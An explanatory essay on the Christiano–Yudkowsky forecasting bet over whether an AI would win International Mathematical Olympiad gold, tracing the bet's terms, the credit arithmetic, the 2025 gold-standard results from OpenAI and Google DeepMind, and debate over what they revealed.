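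The growth question was much closer to Yudkowsky and Christiano's real disagreement than the olympiad question was. In their September 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano's slow takeoff requires the economy to double over four years first.

Christiano offered to bet on it. He gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045, clearly because of automation rather than something like recovery from a pandemic. Four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, well short of a doubling, which would take about 19% a year. Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first, for instance if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that the bet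 was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

He did not accept the other two events as his predictions. He never expected many programmers to earn $10 million, and he thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He would have preferred to bet on a less extreme version, such as a $1 billion training run. They never agreed on terms for a growth bet.

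*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a similar bet, in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if real US output per person rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033, and the odds imply a 20% chance of that. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes a rebound from a recession. Christiano's version left it to him and Yudkowsky to judge whether to exclude rebounds. Even the MacAskill bet's terms would not cleanly separate Christiano's views from Yudkowsky's, because an economist who expects little from AI would take the same side as someone who expects the world to end before growth picks up.

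### What a gold medal would be worth

Christiano wrote the February post after OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved many American school-competition problems and two from the IMO. He wanted to settle the olympiad odds, allow a last chance to change them, and say in advance what he would learn from the result. Neither man staked money. The winner would gain what Christiano called epistemic credit, measured in bits. Each bit doubles one forecaster's weight relative to the other's. Yudkowsky had given a probability of "at least" 16%, but after emailing him, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

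- Gold: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky
- No gold: log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit for Christiano

Someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, but would give Christiano only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if there was no gold. Christiano would need almost eight results without a gold to make up for one with a gold.

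Neither man could expect to gain much. If Christiano's 8% was right, his average gain would be 0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bit. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, his would be 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131, or about 0.05 bit. People would learn much from the bet only if an AI won gold, which both men thought unlikely.

One commenter thought even a doubling was far too strong, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested factors of 1.05 after gold and 1.005 after no gold. Christiano largely agreed. The doubling follows if the two men are treated as rival bettors, but each had thought about the olympiad for only a few hours, and people wanted to compare their models of AI. He moved the doubling to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

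Christiano was also uneasy that other people seemed to be on Yudkowsky's side of the bet, because he would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual position. One commenter believed most people working in deep learning would put the chance of gold above 16%, and an early trader on a play-money market about the bet reported moving it down from 58% to 40%. If many people who did not share Yudkowsky's view of takeoff gave gold a better chance than Christiano did, then a gold medal is weaker evidence for that view than the score suggests.

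Christiano promised some changes to his own beliefs as well. After a gold medal he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of fast takeoff (he wrote "hard takeoff") from 30% to 50%. He thought a win would suggest that the speed of takeoff depends on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on, more than on a slow march of scaling. Together with his 8%, the takeoff figures imply how likely he thought gold was in each kind of world:

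- Gold and fast takeoff together: 0.50 × 0.08 = 4%
- Gold, given fast takeoff: 0.04/0.30 = 13.3%
- Gold, given no fast takeoff: 0.04/0.70 = 5.7%
- Fast takeoff, given no gold: (0.30 − 0.04)/0.92 = 28.3%

Four olympiads without a gold medal should therefore have lowered his probability of fast takeoff only from 30% to about 28%. By the same calculation, gold is twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it does not, and the absence of gold would lower his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 24%.

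Christiano made these large promises even though, in the same post, he described the bet as mostly a brute test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He did not think it bore much on deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. The bet could not test the habit of extending trends, because there was hardly a trend to extend. It also could not test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields or whether investors spend heavily on economically important ones, because theorem-proving was neither crowded nor lucrative. Most of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff were therefore left untested. Yet by his figures, gold was 2.3 times as likely under fast takeoff as under slow takeoff, which is stronger evidence than the factor of two he had backed away from in the footnote. A smaller update would have been more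 consistent with the limits he described.

He would change his views less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. A bronze or silver medal, which he thought about 20% likely, would not change his views at all.

### The terms for the 2025 contest

By early 2025, traders on Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* were arguing over whether the exact wording allowed a new model to win the bet by solving the 2024 paper. Solutions go online soon after each contest, so a model built later might have learned the answers in training. The market would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged a success, and Yudkowsky had told traders there that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled. Christiano first answered that he would judge only on the 2025 olympiad.

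He later posted a much longer comment on Manifold, saying he would concede or claim victory depending on whether there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's IMO problems for gold. His terms were looser than the Grand Challenge's in several ways.

| | IMO Grand Challenge | Christiano's terms for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Formal proofs in the Lean language | Formal proofs in any system, or natural-language proofs |
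| Partial credit | None | None |
| Time | 4.5 hours for each set of three problems | 4.5 hours for each day's three problems |
| Readiness | Developers publish the AI before the first day | Software, settings and computers are in place before the contest; no need to publish |
| Grading | Lean checks each proof within 10 minutes | For natural-language proofs, the company's own verdict, if defensible |

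The Grand Challenge's organisers had called their rules a preliminary proposal, and a participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) observed that nobody ever made them official.

Christiano added conditions to stop a company from picking its best result afterwards. An AI could write many candidate proofs, but it had to choose one to submit. The company could not make a hundred attempts of 4.5 hours each and report only the one that won. If the company would not say how long the system ran, and the design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume the system had exceeded the time limit. He would trust an attempt made within a week of the contest unless there were clear signs that the company had adjusted the system after a failure.

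Letting companies grade their own answers was the weakest part of the terms, since they would benefit from announcing a medal. Christiano expected few disputes because he counted only complete solutions, and there is usually little doubt about whether a proof is fully correct. If there was serious doubt and the company had no defensible claim to gold, he would settle the bet at his own probability that the answers deserved gold.

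The deadline was less clear. In 2021 Yudkowsky had described the capability as "existing by end of 2025", and Christiano had used the same date for his early 4% estimate. But Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the olympiad it attempted, and he noted that Yudkowsky had never objected. He would have given about 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. With Christiano at 10% and Yudkowsky at 16%, a gold medal would be worth 0.68 bit to Yudkowsky instead of 1. Christiano would not love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such an attempt, but he thought it was "not crazy", because they would have been predicting different events.

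Christiano would have given a much higher probability to a version that allowed any past olympiad at any time, which he said was obviously not what they had in mind. But Yudkowsky's original comment proposed testing the AI on past olympiad problems it had not trained on, which is closer to that version than Christiano acknowledged.

Christiano also explained why he thought his odds had been too low. He had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a subject he knew well, and Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast that Yudkowsky most disagreed with. Christiano had raised his odds within a week without any news about AI, so he did not count that early mistake as one about AI forecasting. His wish to be consistent had probably kept his final odds down too. The larger reason was that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. In 2021 he mainly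 feared that a traditional theorem prover would win in a year when 28 points, or four complete solutions, were enough for gold. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.

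## The 2025 olympiad and how the bet was settled

In July 2024, a year before the last olympiad covered by the bet, Google DeepMind's programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 came within one point of a gold medal. They solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, according to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). One more point would still not have won the bet for Yudkowsky, because the programs took up to three days on some problems, far beyond the 4.5-hour limit.

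AlphaProof worked in Lean, the formal language the Grand Challenge had specified. People translated each problem into Lean by hand. A language model then searched for a proof, and Lean checked it. The model trained on every valid proof, which helped it with harder problems. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems in the weeks before the contest. During the contest, it also trained on its own variations of the olympiad problems until it found a full solution.

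AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved either combinatorics problem. Christiano later called this "a pretty good match" for the kinds of problem he had thought machines might solve. He estimated that solving those kinds would be enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years.

### The odds before the contest

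In autumn 2024, traders on Manifold put the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 at about 70%, and one of them suggested it would have been higher without the time limit. The price reached 85% after OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length, and was still 82% in spring 2025. Just before the contest, it had fallen to 45%.

Traders had several reasons for doubt. One on Manifold pointed to a test in which leading language models scored under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest of similar difficulty. Models then improved quickly, and by the time Epoch AI published *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, the best general-purpose ones could solve two of the six USAMO problems. Other traders worried that no lab would meet the time limit or that DeepMind would not enter, so the price reflected the terms of the bet as well as the ability of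 AI.

Even so, people with more than three years of extra evidence put the chance of gold slightly below 50%. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's attempt, recalled that a colleague had asked about IMO gold during Wei's first week at the company. Wei thought it was "really unlikely in 2025".

### Two scores of 35

Contestants sat the exam on 15 and 16 July 2025. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 of the 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Two days later Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had solved the same five problems and earned the same score. Both models read the official questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary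 mathematical prose.

| Christiano's terms | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold | Five | Five |
| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Yes, by the company's account | Yes, by the company's account |
| One final proof for each problem | Yes | Yes |
| System ready before the contest | Announcement three days after the exam, with no sign of later changes | Announcement five days after the exam, with no sign of later changes |
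| No choosing among repeated full attempts | No public record of the runs | No public record of the runs |
| Defensible grading | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators |

Both models scored exactly at the gold cutoff, so either would have missed gold if a grader had taken off one more point. Christiano had said beforehand that he did not want to quibble over whether a solution deserved 6 points or 7.

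Google's grading looked the more official of the two, since IMO coordinators mark the students' work and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. But one coordinator, in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, was sceptical of any claim that coordinators had verified AI results. Company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. When coordinators mark students' work, they follow confidential marking schemes, hear from team leaders and consult one another to keep the marks consistent.

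This is a good reason to distrust the word "officially", but it does not show that the proofs were wrong. Both companies published their proofs, and one reader of the answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 thought all of them would most likely get full marks. Under Christiano's terms, the companies' own grading would have counted anyway.

Dolinar said the IMO could not validate how the models had produced the proofs, including how much computing the companies used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, explained why this matters. He imagined a team leader who gives students several days for each question, rewrites the questions, hands out textbooks, lets the team work together or offers hints. The leader might also submit only the team's best answer, or withdraw quietly if nobody has a good one. Under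 these conditions, students who could not count on a bronze medal might reliably win gold. Tao said he would not comment on any company's results unless it had disclosed its method before the contest.

One commentator replied that these details matter mainly for comparing AI models with each other, since 99.99% of high-school students would still almost always score zero with nearly all of that help. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the results were trivial, but settling a bet requires a more exact one.

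Christiano's terms allowed some of what Tao described, such as working on many approaches in parallel. Google had also given its model general tips on olympiad problems and a collection of good solutions, which the terms allowed as long as the setup was fixed before the exam. The terms forbade extra time, repeated full attempts and changes after a failure, but the only evidence on those points was the companies' own statements.

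A third company, Harmonic, came closer to the original Grand Challenge by publishing formal proofs of the same five problems, so a computer could check every step. But the mathematician Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the formal systems needed specially written versions of the questions and still took days. If that applied to all of Harmonic's proofs, its entry was too slow to settle the bet.

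### Christiano's concession

The Manifold price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A commenter under Christiano's 2022 post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. According to a later comment, the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

A gold within days of the exam met both men's versions of the deadline, so their old disagreement about it no longer mattered and Yudkowsky earned the full bit of credit.

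### The hardest-problem claim

Christiano did better on a separate forecast, in which he gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. In 2024 problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so his rule selected problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved and which Google DeepMind called the hardest of the contest. If Christiano had gone by the students' results instead of his rule, he would have chosen problem 6, and his forecast would have been right only because of the time limit.

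In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 6. Neither lab's model solved it. OpenAI's model submitted no solution, and Wei said it "knew" it didn't have a correct one. No AI had reached even silver standard by the 2022 and 2023 contests, so the event Christiano thought unlikely never happened.

Christiano gets little credit against Yudkowsky for this, because Yudkowsky never gave a number. If Yudkowsky had given twice Christiano's figure, as with gold, and said 8%, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.96/0.92), or about 0.06 bit. Even if Yudkowsky had said 16%, Christiano would have gained only 0.19 bit, compared with the 1 bit he lost on the medal.

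He had been more confident that machines would struggle with the hardest problems, especially those that need a one-off idea, than that they would miss a medal. Over the two contests, AI solved only one of the four combinatorics problems, problem 1 of 2025, which was the easiest on that paper.

### The method that won

Christiano had mainly worried that a theorem prover in the style of GPT-f might win gold in a year when solving four problems was enough. In 2025 gold required five, and the systems that earned it were language models that wrote proofs in prose without a formal checker.

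Yudkowsky's guess had been closer to the 2024 system. He had wondered whether mathematics might get its own version of AlphaGo, and AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The 2025 models used different methods, and neither man had described anything like them in 2021. OpenAI credited its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to letting the model reason for hours. Google gave its model extra training on theorem-proving data, and the model explored several possible solutions at once and combined them.

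Christiano's remark that public progress had run near the 90th percentile of his expectations fits his odds quite well, since an event with an 8% chance should happen mainly when progress is unusually fast. But it does not show that the odds were good. A forecaster whose expectations are too narrow will also see outcomes at the 90th percentile, and will see them more often than a well-calibrated one. One field over four years is too little evidence to determine which kind of forecaster he was.

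### How much the medal revealed about AI

The strongest doubts about the medal's importance concerned the exam. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings from US team coach Evan Chen, on a scale where 50 means "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | How the two labs' models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
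| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it much as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not solve it |

An olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. The 2025 olympiad had only one hard problem, and only two other problems since 2000 had received such a high difficulty rating. The other five problems in 2025 were all rated 25 or below. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems rated that low.

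AI could already solve problems at this level. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 on Chen's scale in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the olympiad, solved problem 3 when testers took the best of four answers, and it came fairly close on two more. The medal showed only that the new models could solve problems up to a difficulty somewhere between 25 and 50, a range that earlier results had reached.

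Later work with public models supports this argument. Huang and Yang reported in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* that any of three released models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reach gold by checking and correcting its own proofs. But a commenter under the coordinator's post noted that people using Gemini this way had given it some help, such as suggesting induction for problem 1. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than an unaided entry, but it still makes a secret leap inside OpenAI or Google less likely.

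The easy exam also worked against Christiano in the bet. In a year with the usual two hard problems, the same models might have solved only the other four and scored 28 points, one short of the 2024 gold cutoff. Christiano had learned from past exams that a medal could depend on the luck of the exam.

Epoch AI did see a gain in reliability. Each model submitted one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Since no program can check a proof written in prose, this suggested that labs might also be able to train models to be reliable at other work that only experts can judge.

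OpenAI's researchers emphasised that point much more. Noam Brown stressed that earlier game-playing AIs had mastered one narrow domain after years of specialised work, whereas OpenAI's model was a general reasoning model with new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. Sheryl Hsu, also on the team, noted that the company had gone from 12% on the AIME, an easier American contest, to IMO gold in about 15 months. In 2024, Google's programs had needed experts to translate the problems and up to three days to solve them. A year later, its model worked directly from the English text within the time limit.

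Sceptics answered that mathematical proofs are a poor test of hard-to-verify work, because a computer can in principle check them once they are translated into a formal language. OpenAI had not released the model, so outsiders could not test whether its method worked elsewhere. Epoch AI was persuasive about how difficult the problems were, but the difficulty ratings were not enough to establish how general the method was without later results from similar models.

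### From olympiads to research

Few mathematicians expected the medal to lead quickly to research. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the mathematicians there. He called it a "big open question" whether AI would get from school techniques to modern research. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year.

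Before the 2026 olympiad, traders on Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* put the chance that an AI would get every problem right at 62%. Research mathematics still looked much harder. A comment on the same page reported that AI working alone had solved only two of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof.

By August 2026, though, METR had found that mathematical discoveries were coming faster. A sudden run of solved problems does not settle the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because mathematicians count a problem as solved only when the solution is complete. If many problems need roughly the same level of ability, an AI that improves steadily could solve none of them for years and then many at once.
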